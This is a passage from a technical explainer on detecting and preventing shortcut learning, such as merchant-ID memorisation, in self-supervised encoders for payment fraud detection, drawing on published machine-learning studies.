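where $L(r)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $D(r)$ is the average number of extra bits per example because the rule predicts less well than the best possible one. With little data, a short rule has the lowest cost even if it is inaccurate. With more data, accuracy matters more, and a longer rule can become worthwhile.

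Tests of the theory used handwritten digits with two kinds of shortcut, colour and watermarks. Colour was easy to use but often less reliable than shape, so the theory predicts that more data will move a network from colour to shape. The watermarks were highly predictive, but the network had to memorise them one by one, so the theory predicts that more data will move it from shape to watermarks. The features that networks learned changed in the predicted order.

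Merchant IDs resemble the watermarks. In the earlier example with 20 categories, behaviour left 2.3 bits of uncertainty about each payment's category and the merchant ID left none. Storing one merchant's category takes about 4.3 bits, so memorising it saves bits from the second payment onwards. A network doesn't store facts this efficiently, but the calculation shows that more payments at the same merchants make memorising more worthwhile, while many more merchants with one payment each do not.

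Evidence on model size is just as mixed. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) finds that larger models learn rarer tasks in a toy setting, but doesn't test shortcuts. Shah and colleagues' network with 2,000 hidden units still ignored 249 harder features when one simple feature was available. Hermann and colleagues found more bias in deeper networks. A larger payment model might learn more about unusual habits, but it could also memorise more of the small merchants.

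## How can a shortcut be detected before deployment?

Engineers can test a payment model on merchants that were absent from its training data. They can also change or remove merchant codes to see how much the model depends on them. They usually need several tests, because a model can contain information about merchants without using it, and can use that information without failing on new merchants.

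### Holding out merchants

In a merchant-held-out split, engineers remove all payments to a chosen group of merchants from the training data, then test the model on those payments. A score well below the model's score on merchants it was trained on is a warning sign of a shortcut. The held-out merchants have to be absent from both the pretraining data and the labelled fraud data, so engineers must choose them before pretraining starts.

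A random split puts most merchants in both the training and test sets, and a split by date adds only a few new merchants to the test set, so engineers have to score the new merchants separately. These merchants make a realistic test, but they may have too few frauds to measure the model's performance, and chargebacks on the latest payments may not have arrived yet.

Splitting the data by the wrong group can also hide a shortcut. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays that used embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained to match medical images with captions. The team split the data by patient, so nobody appeared in both training and test data, and the classifier's accuracy was 88.6%. But the X-rays came from two collections, one of which contained no COVID-19 cases. The classifier was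 right about every test image from that collection but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images from the other. The overall accuracy did not reveal this gap because the training and test data each included images from both collections.

Similarly, in genetics, programs meant to identify the mutations that drive cancer had learned to recognise genes instead, according to *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*. The usual precaution of separating similar genetic sequences when splitting the data doesn't address this problem.

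For payments, holding out whole companies is safest. If engineers hold out one branch of a chain and train on the others, the model may still recognise the chain's name in the description.

### Splitting by customer and merchant

A strict test uses new customers as well as new merchants, so that the model can't rely on recognising people. Engineers can't simply divide the data into two parts that share neither, because a few big supermarkets connect almost everyone. Instead, they can divide the customers and the merchants separately. If they hold out 20% of each, and payments are spread evenly, they get four blocks:

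| | Training merchants | Held-out merchants |
|---|---|---|
| **Training customers** | 64% of payments, for training | 16%, left out of training |
| **Held-out customers** | 16%, to test known merchants | 4%, to test new merchants |

The bottom row compares known and new merchants for the same customers. The two groups should have a similar mix of sizes and categories. Otherwise, the comparison might mostly reflect one large supermarket, or a type of business that was missing from the training data.

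The block for new merchants can contain too few frauds for a precise estimate. With a million payments and a fraud rate of 0.12%, it would contain 40,000 payments and about 48 frauds. If a model caught half the frauds, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. Engineers could divide the merchants into five groups and hold out each in turn. This would bring the total to 240 frauds and the margin to about 6 points, but they would have to pretrain the encoder five times.

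A held-out customer has usually paid both known and held-out merchants, so the tester must also choose which payments to keep in the history. Keeping all of them simulates a bank that encounters a few new merchants at a time. Keeping only the payments to held-out merchants simulates a launch in a new country, but it also shortens the history, so a fair comparison would use equally short histories of payments to known merchants.

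### Solving the proxy task from the merchant code alone

A single-field baseline shows whether the data make a shortcut possible. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the general procedure, which is to keep only one part of the input in the training and test data, train a new model from scratch, and test it.

Engineers can test how well merchant codes alone solve the proxy task, and they may not need a neural network to do it. If the task is to predict hidden categories, they can look up each merchant's most common category in the training data. If the task is to match two halves of a history, they can count the payments to each merchant and pick the candidate with the most similar counts. Suppose the full encoder picks the right half out of 64 candidates 93% of the time, and an engineer comparing only merchant counts would pick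 it 90% of the time. The encoder could then have solved most of the task without learning about spending habits.

This kind of test is well known from research on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model should not be able to answer reliably without the premise. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large dataset for this task. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer.

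The people who wrote the hypotheses introduced the clues. They often used words like "nobody" and "no" to contradict a premise. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the premises described photos of dogs. Length was another clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested ten datasets in the same way. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a model that received both sentences (80.6%).

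A high baseline score doesn't prove that the full model uses the shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that the full models relied heavily on clues in the hypotheses, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

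Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise by rewriting the premises of 300 SNLI examples so that the right answer changed but the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that ignored the premise would have repeated its old answer. RoBERTa, which saw both the premise and the hypothesis, got about 73% of the new answers right on average. Its accuracy ranged from 90% when the label changed from contradiction to entailment to 42% when it changed from neutral to entailment.

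A model may depend more on merchant codes than on the clues in SNLI hypotheses. About a third of SNLI could not be solved from the hypothesis alone, and a model could learn to use the premise from those examples. If merchant codes solve 99% of a proxy task, the model has only the remaining 1% of examples from which to learn about behaviour.

A low baseline doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because a clue may need two fields. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding code words to the premise and hypothesis. For example, A with B meant "implies", while A with F meant "contradicts", so only the two words together revealed the answer. They also found a natural example, in which adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised a classifier's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, even though the extra word would seem useless to a person. In payments, a chain's name and a city may each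 be common, while the two together identify one shop. Engineers should therefore test likely combinations as well as single fields.

### Removing or shuffling one field

To find out whether a trained model uses the merchant code, engineers can change the code in the test data and score the model again without retraining it. If the scores fall sharply, the model depends on the field. The meaning of the fall depends on the change:

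| Change to the merchant ID | Effect on knowledge about the merchant | Effect on repeat visits | Conflict with the category code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with "unknown" | Removed | Hidden | No |
| Shuffle among all payments | Replaced with another merchant's | Mostly destroyed | Usually |
| Shuffle within each category | Replaced with a similar merchant's | Mostly destroyed | No |
| Relabel consistently | Removed, unless the new ID shares a row | Preserved | Only if the new ID shares a row |

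Shuffling merchant IDs among all payments can exaggerate how much the model depends on them, because it produces records that could never occur, such as a dentist's ID with a petrol station's category. Shuffling IDs only within categories and comparing the result with the relabelling test helps to separate what the model has learned about particular merchants from the useful information that a customer has paid the same merchant before.

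Replacing every ID with "unknown" can also make predictions worse if the model rarely received that value in training. This is less of a problem in masked prediction, because training regularly hides the merchant. In the earlier example with 20 equally common categories, suppose engineers hide the merchant as well as the category. The model has learned nothing useful from behaviour if its uncertainty rises from zero to about 4.3 bits, but a rise to only 2.3 bits means it has learned about behaviour as well as merchants.

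*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses the same principle to test AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. The researchers move a misleading cue but leave the error where it is, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

A test that removes one field can miss a shortcut when another field contains the same information. If the merchant's name is still in the description, removing the merchant ID may change little. Engineers can check for this by removing both fields together.

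### The two-by-two diagnosis

To find out how well a model could do without the merchant ID, engineers can pretrain one model with the ID and one without it, then test both on known and held-out merchants. Removing the ID from a model that was trained with it doesn't show this. The scores below are invented and measure recall in the top-scoring 1% of payments.

| | Known merchants | Held-out merchants |
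|---|---|---|
| **With merchant ID** | 60% | 31% |
| **Without merchant ID** | 48% | 45% |

The model without the merchant ID scores 3 points lower on held-out merchants than on known ones, so the held-out merchants are only slightly harder. The model with the ID scores 29 points lower. Adding the ID raises the score by 12 points on known merchants and lowers it by 14 on held-out ones, as a harmful shortcut would.

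Other patterns have different explanations:

| With ID, known → held-out | Without ID, known → held-out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% → 45% | 48% → 45% | The model uses the ID at known merchants and relies on behaviour at new ones |
| 60% → 57% | 48% → 45% | The model uses something that carries over, such as repeat visits |
| 60% → 40% | 48% → 28% | New merchants are harder, or both models recognise merchants from another field |
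| 49% → 45% | 48% → 45% | The model hardly uses the ID |

In the first pattern, a team that tested only the model with the ID would see a worrying 15-point drop. But removing the ID would make the model worse at known merchants and no better at new ones.

Engineers should compare the models within each column before comparing the columns, because the two groups of merchants can differ in difficulty and fraud rate. They should also repeat the experiment with different groups of merchants, since a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

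Training on fraud labels can also make a model memorise merchants, so the grid alone doesn't show whether the proxy task caused the shortcut. To check, engineers can fill in the same grid with proxy-task scores measured before the model receives any fraud labels. If the pattern already appears, pretraining is enough to cause it. A good result is less reassuring when IDs are hashed, because hashing can hide the failure in the matching task.

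### Probing the embedding

Engineers can also use a probe to test whether an embedding contains a merchant's identity. For example, they train the probe to predict from a customer's embedding which of 1,000 merchants that customer visits most, then test it on other customers. If the probe does far better than always guessing the most popular merchant, the embedding contains information about merchants.

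A probe may be able to identify the merchant from an embedding even if the merchant ID contributed little, because a city and a category can narrow the choice to a few shops. Engineers should therefore train a second probe on embeddings from an encoder that never received the ID. If the first probe is right 70% of the time and the second 65%, most of the first probe's accuracy comes from other fields. Neither probe can name a merchant that was absent from its own training data. For new merchants, engineers can instead check whether the embeddings of two payments to the same merchant are more similar than those of payments to two similar merchants.

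A probe may recover merchant identity from the embedding very accurately even if the model doesn't rely on it. The fraud classifier might not use that part of the embedding, and the encoder might represent habits equally well. Low probe accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a simple classifier may miss information that a larger one could extract.

Engineers can test whether a model relies on a shortcut by reversing the shortcut's correlation with the label in the test data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses this test. In one task, a model must detect fluid around the lungs, and the possible shortcut is the patient's sex. If most patients with fluid are men in the training data and women in the test data, a model that relies on sex will do badly. Müller and Berens also examined the embeddings directly and found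 differences between methods that did not appear in the classification scores.

Engineers could do the same with payments by choosing a test set in which merchants that had a lot of fraud in the training period have mostly legitimate payments, and merchants that had little fraud have more of it. A model that has memorised each merchant's fraud rate would then rank many payments in the wrong order.

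### Attribution

Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs, to estimate how much each one contributed. Kauffmann and colleagues used one called BiLRP to explain why an encoder gives two images similar embeddings. It works backwards through the network and produces a score for each pair of features, one from each image:

$$
\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))
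$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding of $x$, and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) divides that number among the features of $x$. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying each contribution from one image by each contribution from the other.

In the COVID-19 example, BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of positive X-rays as similar partly because both images contained printed text. This helps explain the false alarms, and the researchers could find this shortcut without knowing which collection each image came from.

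They then examined three general-purpose encoders. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from altered copies of one image, and CLIP learns by matching images with text. CLIP matched photos of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. In photos of fish, all three relied on the people and made little use of the fish. To measure the effect, they tested classifiers on truck photos with a logo added to each one, and on a balanced set of fish photos that all included people.

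| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo clearly affected CLIP more than the other encoders. The fish results are less clear, because even the network trained on labels lost 2 points, so those photos may be harder. That could explain most of CLIP's 2.7-point loss, but not all of the 7.5 points Barlow Twins lost. Kauffmann and colleagues think SimCLR and Barlow Twins focus on people because a person in the middle of a photo is enough to match two crops of it.

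The team found a similar problem in industrial inspection. A simple system for spotting defective products relied partly on fine detail in the background of photos. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the photos, which smoothed out this detail, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested the approach only on images but expect it to work on other data. For payments, engineers could split a customer's history into two halves and add up the scores for each pair of fields, one from each half. If the similarity between the halves is 0.9 and pairs of merchant IDs contribute 0.8 of it, the encoder is probably matching merchants.

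Attribution is less reliable when engineers don't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to use known shortcuts, and tests whether three types of explanation would reveal those shortcuts to someone who didn't know about them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more encouraging results for some methods, using a test that compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut.

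This difficulty is smaller for merchant IDs because they have their own column, so engineers know where to look. But many attribution methods compare the real input with one in which the feature is "absent", and the result depends on the value used to represent absence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that zero, a common default, is often a bad choice. An all-zero ID corresponds to no real merchant, so it would be better to average over many real merchants and check that the result stays similar.

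### Looking for unnamed shortcuts

All the tests so far require someone to suspect the merchant code. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, look for shortcuts in images without naming one first. They divide the images into two clusters by their embeddings, pick the most typical images from each, and find the patches in these that differ most from those in the other cluster. A language model then describes what the patches have in common. A person can decide whether the description sounds like a shortcut, or an automatic rule can pick the cluster that contains mostly one class and in which the model is confidently wrong about the exceptions.

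To check that the patches mattered, the researchers removed them from the test images without retraining the model. They measured accuracy on the group that the shortcut harmed most, such as arthritic knees with a tag that usually appeared on healthy ones.

| Images | Shortcut | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Coloured bandages | 51.7% | 61.0% |
| Knee X-rays | Hospital tags | 37.3% | 80.0% |
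| Cartons and storage chests | Chinese characters | 69.0% | 75.0% |

In a separate study, 50 people using the written descriptions correctly identified the shortcuts 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% by chance. Their task was easier than finding a shortcut from scratch, because the team had already checked that the right answer was among the options. The method did less well on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos. The researchers expected it to find gender, but it picked out clothing colour, jewellery and neckties.

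For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to suggest shortcuts as short programs, such as a check for a particular word. The method keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to an answer, then edits each one out of real examples to test whether the classifier's predictions change. On a language inference dataset, this test confirmed nine of ten patterns for the BERT model but only six for RoBERTa. On sentiment classification, it confirmed none. A pattern's link to an answer in the data therefore did not reliably show that a model used it.

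This approach might suit payments well, because a program can easily check a rule such as "the same merchant appears in both halves". Engineers could then change the records to break the rule and measure the effect.

Researchers sometimes use sparse autoencoders to find unknown features inside a network. These autoencoders rewrite an embedding as a longer list of numbers, most close to zero, so that each number is easier to interpret. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) instead use them to locate a shortcut they already know about. They need some images labelled as having the shortcut or not, so that they can look for the numbers that correlate with it.

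Setting 1% of these numbers to zero, using 25 labelled images from each of four groups, raised one network's accuracy on the worst-affected skin lesions from 33.5% to 74.9%. On photos of birds, it raised an older network's accuracy from 20.2% to only 41.2%, while a simpler method that rebalances the data reached 53.1%. Payment records name the merchant, so engineers would already have these labels and could look for numbers that are large only for payments to one merchant.

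Automatic searches can still miss shortcuts or describe them only vaguely. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports that a search clearly identified three of the four shortcuts that models had learned, with no false alarms, but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover natural correlations, such as the link between a merchant and its category, so a method like this could overlook that link.

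### Which tests to run first

The cheapest tests use predictions and data that a team already has, while the most expensive require pretraining the encoder again. A sensible order would be:

1. **Rescore existing predictions.** Take the results on later data and calculate a separate score for merchants with no payments in the training data.
2. **Run the single-field baseline.** This may only require counting.
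3. **Change the merchant codes in the test data.** Hide, shuffle and relabel them, scoring the trained model once for each change.
4. **Probe the embeddings.** This means training a small classifier, plus another for comparison.
5. **Run attribution on a sample of pairs.** The computing cost is modest, but engineers may have to adapt the method to their network.
6. **Search for unnamed shortcuts.** This is most useful if the model makes errors that the known fields can't explain.
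7. **Fill in the two-by-two table.** This requires pretraining at least two encoders. A team could start with small ones, although a larger encoder might memorise more merchants.

A team preparing to enter a new country should do the last step even if the earlier ones find nothing, because only that step measures whether the model would do better there without the merchant ID.

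## How can the proxy task be changed so that the shortcut stops working?

If engineers know what the shortcut is, they can hide every field that gives away the answer, choose matching pairs that don't share the shortcut, or choose negatives that do share it. An adversarial "lens" and implicit feature modification make the task harder without requiring engineers to identify the shortcut. In the clearest payment result, better negatives raised recall from 5.64% to 24.62%, but the shortcut was how active a customer had been rather than which merchants they used.

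### Hiding related fields together

When engineers hide a payment's category, they can also hide its merchant ID, description and city. The model then can't use those fields to look up the category, or to find another payment at the same merchant and copy its category. TabBERT hides fields independently, so when it hides the category, it hides both the merchant's name and city only about 2% of the time.

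In the earlier example with 20 categories, behaviour can then reduce the model's uncertainty from 4.3 to 2.3 bits, so learning about behaviour lowers the loss.

In *PMI-Masking*, Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020) tested the same idea on text. BERT splits unusual words into fragments, so "eigenvalue" becomes "e", "igen", "val" and "ue". If training hides only "igen", the model can fill it in from the other fragments and ignore the rest of the sentence.

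To measure the harm, the team shrank the vocabulary from about 30,000 fragments to 2,000, which raised the average number of fragments per word from 1.08 to 2.06. When they hid fragments individually during training, the smaller vocabulary lowered the score on SQuAD2.0, a question-answering test, from 79.3 to 72.8. When they hid whole words, the score fell only from 79.7 to 77.6.

Common phrases cause the same problem, so Levine and colleagues looked for words that occur together much more often than chance would predict. Their measure for two words is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

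$$
\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log p(ab) - \log p(a) - \log p(b)
$$

Here $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the frequencies of the two words in the training text, and $p(ab)$ is the frequency of the two-word phrase. For a longer phrase, they considered every way of cutting it into parts and took the lowest score. "Kuala Lumpur is" scores poorly because "is" has little to do with the other two words. They selected 800,000 phrases of two to five words and always hid each one as a unit.

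After a million training steps, phrase masking scored 81.4 on SQuAD2.0, compared with 79.6 for hiding single fragments and 80.3 for hiding random runs of words. It reached the final score of the random runs in about half as many steps. After 2.4 million steps on the same text, random runs nearly caught up. When the team added more than twice the original amount of text, phrase masking kept a clearer lead, at 84.9 to 83.3 on the test set.

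The model trained on whole phrases was much worse at filling in a single hidden fragment. Its perplexity was 21.85, equivalent to choosing among about 22 equally likely fragments, compared with 2.96 for the model trained on single fragments. A team that judged the two models by this easy task would have picked the one with the worse downstream results.

Engineers can also use PMI to decide which payment fields to group. If a merchant belongs to only one category, the PMI between the merchant and the category is −log₂ of the category's frequency, which is 4.3 bits in the example. If nearly every payment is in dollars, the PMI between the currency and the category is close to zero, so engineers don't need to hide the currency. PMI can be misleadingly high for values that appear only once or twice, so engineers should average it over all the values of a field.

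Joint masking stops the lookup within one payment, but the merchant IDs in the customer's other payments stay visible. A model could still learn that people who shop at merchant 417 often buy petrol, which wouldn't help with a new merchant. The text experiments are evidence that joint masking improves what a model learns, but they used mostly familiar words, so they don't show that the model can handle new identifiers.

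### Matching pairs with no merchant in common

In contrastive learning, engineers can remove the shortcut from the pairs. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, propose that the two pieces in a pair should share everything the downstream task needs and as little else as possible. If $x$ is the original record, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two pieces, and $y$ is the downstream label, the best pieces solve

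$$
\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)
$$

The researchers tested this with videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photo. The encoder had to match the early frames with a later one, which the researchers altered to share only the features they chose. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the digit and the type of background from the embeddings. Guessing would give an error of about 90% on either task.

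| What the two pieces share | Error on the digit | Error on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% |

When the pieces shared both the digit and the background, the encoder learned almost nothing about the digit. Removing the background from the pair fixed this, but the encoder then no longer learned about the background.

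For payments, engineers could split each history into an earlier and a later half, then find the merchants that appear in both. For each shared merchant, they would delete its payments from one half, chosen at random. The halves would have no merchant in common, so the encoder couldn't match them by a shared ID. Payment records already identify the merchant, so engineers wouldn't need the labels or clustering that researchers needed in speaker recognition to find matching clips from different recordings.

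The deletions also remove some habits. If a customer does a big shop at the same supermarket every Saturday, all those payments end up in one half, so training does little to make the encoder represent the habit. Both halves can show it only if the customer also uses other supermarkets. Hiding the merchant ID in one half, while keeping the payments, would preserve more of the behaviour and still block the shortcut, as long as the payment description doesn't name the merchant.

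Another shortcut could remain. Merchants in the same shopping centre attract the same customers, so an encoder could learn which merchant IDs tend to appear together and use this to match the halves.

Too little shared information can be as harmful as too much. Tian and colleagues matched pairs of 64-pixel patches from the same photo and moved them progressively further apart. Downstream accuracy rose, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels, and then fell. Finding the best separation for payment histories would probably also require experiments, and it could differ between fraud detection and credit scoring.

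### Choosing negatives that match on the easy feature

A shortcut also stops working if the wrong candidates share the feature it relies on. Han and colleagues used this approach in TRIDENT-Seq to stop the model from matching histories by activity level, since a customer with three recent payments is easy to tell from one with three hundred.

Pretraining has five steps:

1. The older 60% of a customer's history goes into the encoder. The history must contain at least two payments.
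2. A fixed formula turns the remaining 40% into 24 numbers. They describe the spread of amounts and dates, how regular the gaps between payments are, how varied the attributes are, and how often attributes such as the card or device change from one payment to the next.
3. A second formula gives the later part an activity profile of three numbers.
4. The customer's true later part competes only against later parts with a similar profile from the same batch. If there are none, it competes against the whole batch.
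5. Training rewards the encoder for picking the true one.

For a later part with $m$ payments, where payment $j$ has amount $a_j$ and happened $\delta_j$ days before the payment that the bank wants to score, the activity profile is

$$
\pi = \Big(\log\big(1 + \textstyle\sum_j \log(1 + a_j)\big),\ \ \log(1 + m),\ \ \log\big(1 + \textstyle\sum_j \delta_j\big)\Big)
$$

Two profiles count as similar if the absolute differences between their three numbers add up to at most 1.5. Han and colleagues note that this allows about a 4.5-fold difference in one quantity if the other two agree. But extra payments usually raise all three numbers, so the limit on payment counts is tighter. For example, if one customer made 10 payments of $50 with an average age of 15 days, another customer with 16 such payments would qualify as a negative, but one with 17 would not.

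The loss is InfoNCE with a restricted set of candidates. If $z_i$ is the encoder's output for customer $i$ after a small extra layer, $f_j$ is the processed summary of customer $j$'s later payments, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of allowed candidates, including the true one, then

$$
\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp\left(s(z_i, f_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \exp\left(s(z_i, f_j)/\tau\right)}
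$$

Training also uses two smaller losses. One makes the encoder predict the customer's activity level directly, and the other discourages it from giving all customers nearly identical embeddings.

The team changed one part at a time to find out which parts mattered, then fine-tuned each model on the company's wallet business. The table gives recall when the system flags 0.5% of traffic. The smaller training set contained only 76 positive examples.

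| Version | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.62% | 28.44% |
| Random candidates | 5.64% | 7.38% |
| Each history paired with another customer's later payments | 14.62% | 16.22% |
| No activity prediction | 15.10% | 16.38% |
| No loss to keep embeddings apart | 16.14% | 17.21% |
| Neither of the two extra losses | 14.37% | 16.07% |

Random candidates did worse than wrong pairs, even though wrong pairs can't teach the encoder how a customer's behaviour continues. Both versions kept the two extra losses, so the random candidates seem to have actively harmed the encoder. The size of the candidate set wasn't the cause, because there were as many random candidates as matched ones.

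The team pretrained and fine-tuned each version only once. When it fine-tuned the full method three times in a separate comparison, recall with 10% of the labels had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The small differences among the last four rows are therefore not meaningful, but a 19-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Han and colleagues didn't test which features each encoder had learned. We can reasonably infer from the recall figures that the encoder relied on activity level, but they don't prove it.

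The experiment doesn't show what would happen with merchant codes, because the encoder didn't receive information linking payments to merchants. Even with that information, matching by ID would be difficult under this design. The 24-number summary records how varied the attributes are and how often they change, but not which card, device or merchant they refer to, so the encoder would have no ID from the later payments to match with one from the earlier payments.

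### Matching on merchants, and what the encoder then loses

Engineers could apply the same idea to merchants by using customers who share a favourite merchant as each other's negatives. In the four-cardholder example, an encoder that uses only favourite merchants would then give all four candidates a similarity of 1. Training would now favour habits, because this encoder's loss would rise from 0.00014 to 1.39, while an encoder that uses habits would keep its loss of 0.14 if the habits were as distinctive as before.

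Suitable negatives may be hard to find, because customers with the same favourite merchant often differ in the other merchants they use. An encoder could still identify the match from those other merchants. Choosing negatives that share a customer's whole set of merchants would prevent this, but few customers have nearly identical sets.

Matching the negatives to the true match also has a drawback. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson and colleagues) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an encoder with the lowest possible loss must ignore any feature shared by the true match and all the negatives. In the paper's experiments, images had one of ten colours, shapes and textures. With an easy matching task, encoders learned colour well and the other two features poorly. When the task was made harder by emphasising similar negatives, they learned shape and texture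 better but colour worse.

### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to avoid this trade-off. It imagines an adversary that can move each candidate's embedding a short distance, ε, to make the match as hard as possible. The best move is always to push the true match away from the customer's embedding and pull the negatives towards it. Engineers therefore don't have to run an adversary, only to subtract ε from the true match's similarity and add it to the others:

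$$
\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{\exp\left((s_{\text{true}} - \varepsilon)/\tau\right)}{\exp\left((s_{\text{true}} - \varepsilon)/\tau\right) + \sum_i \exp\left((s_i + \varepsilon)/\tau\right)}
$$

Training minimises the average of this altered loss and the ordinary one. The ordinary loss lets the encoder keep the features it already uses, while the altered loss pushes it to learn others. The change takes two lines of code and adds no computing time.

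On the images with three features, the method improved the recognition of colour, shape and texture together, at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real data were smaller. On photos from 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on ε. On lung scans, the embeddings explained 61.5% of the variation in a breathing test, up from 56.6%, but results for some other medical measures hardly changed.

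Merchant IDs may be too strong a shortcut for such a small adjustment. In the original four-cardholder batch, with ε = 0.1 and a temperature of 0.1, the gap between the right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8. This raises the training signal sevenfold, but only to about 0.001, which is still tiny. A larger ε would produce a stronger signal, but nothing in the loss favours features that also work for new merchants, so the encoder could respond by moving the merchants' vectors further apart instead of learning cardholders' habits.

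### An adversarial lens

Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, train a second network to remove shortcuts from the input. This network, which they call a lens, makes small changes to each image before the encoder receives it. If $F$ is the encoder with its prediction layer, $G$ is the lens, $x$ is an image and $y$ is the answer to the proxy task, the two networks have opposing goals:

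$$
\text{encoder: } \min_F\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(G(x)), y\big) \qquad
\text{lens: } \min_G\ -\mathcal{L}\big(F(G(x)), y\big) + \lambda \lVert x - G(x) \rVert^2
$$

The last term penalises the lens for changing the image, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without this term, the lens could erase the picture. The penalty favours small changes that make the task much harder, and hiding a shortcut often does this with the smallest penalty.

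To test this, the team stamped a small arrow on each photo and trained a network to predict how far the photo had been rotated, which the arrow gave away. A classifier using the resulting embeddings recognised the objects with 17.8% accuracy. With the lens, accuracy rose to 76.8%, close to the 81.8% reached on photos without arrows. When the team used an artificial colour fringe as the shortcut instead, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%.

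The lens also helped with four proxy tasks on ordinary ImageNet photos:

| Proxy task | Accuracy without lens | Accuracy with lens |
|---|---|---|
| Tell how far a photo has been turned | 46.6% | 48.6% |
| Match altered copies of a photo | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Tell where a patch belongs | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| Put shuffled patches in order | 37.2% | 40.9% |

These gains are much smaller than those with the arrow, probably in part because training already included the usual precautions, such as shifting patches and changing colours. For three of the tasks, the researchers also left out the step that randomly turned images grey, and the lens at least made up for its absence.

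Engineers can compare images before and after the lens to see what it removed. In the rotation task it hid text and watermarks, and in the patch task it mostly altered colour fringes. Those fringes come from the same camera defect that had surprised Doersch and colleagues, and no one had programmed the lens to target them.

Training against an adversary doesn't always remove the shortcut. Jenni and colleagues trained their repainting network against the network that detects the repainting, but this alone didn't stop the detector from using traces that the repainting left.

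A lens for payments would need a different penalty, because a merchant ID can't be altered slightly. Engineers could let the lens hide a limited number of fields in each payment. If the task were to predict the category, the lens would probably learn to hide the merchant ID first, and then the description. This would amount to joint masking, with the lens selecting the groups of fields.

### Lost information

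The main objection to all these methods is that they may remove useful features. Minderer and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can't distinguish a worthless watermark from a dog's eyes, because both reveal which way up a photo is. A lens for payment data could similarly hide a sudden change of card, which may be important for detecting fraud.

Experiments on images show that too many precautions against shortcuts can reduce downstream accuracy. In *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum*, Keshav and Delattre (2020) trained a small network to reorder shuffled patches. Randomly shifting the patches improved its downstream accuracy, but adding two more precautions to the shifts lowered it. They got better results by starting without shifts and increasing them gradually, so that the network could first learn from the complete images.

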